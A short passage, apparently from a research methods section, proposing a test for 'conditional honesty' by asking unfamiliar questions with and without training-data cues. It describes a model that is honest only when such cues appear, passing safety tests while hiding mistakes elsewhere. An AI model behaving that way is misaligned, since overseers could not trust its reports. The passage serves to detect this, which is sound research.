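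The experimenter should also look for conditional honesty, the counterpart of what Dubiński and colleagues found. To do this, the experimenter would ask each unfamiliar question twice, once with cues from the training data, such as a mention of a log or a pharmacy, and once without them. A model that is honest only when the cues are present could pass a safety test that resembles its training data and still hide mistakes elsewhere.
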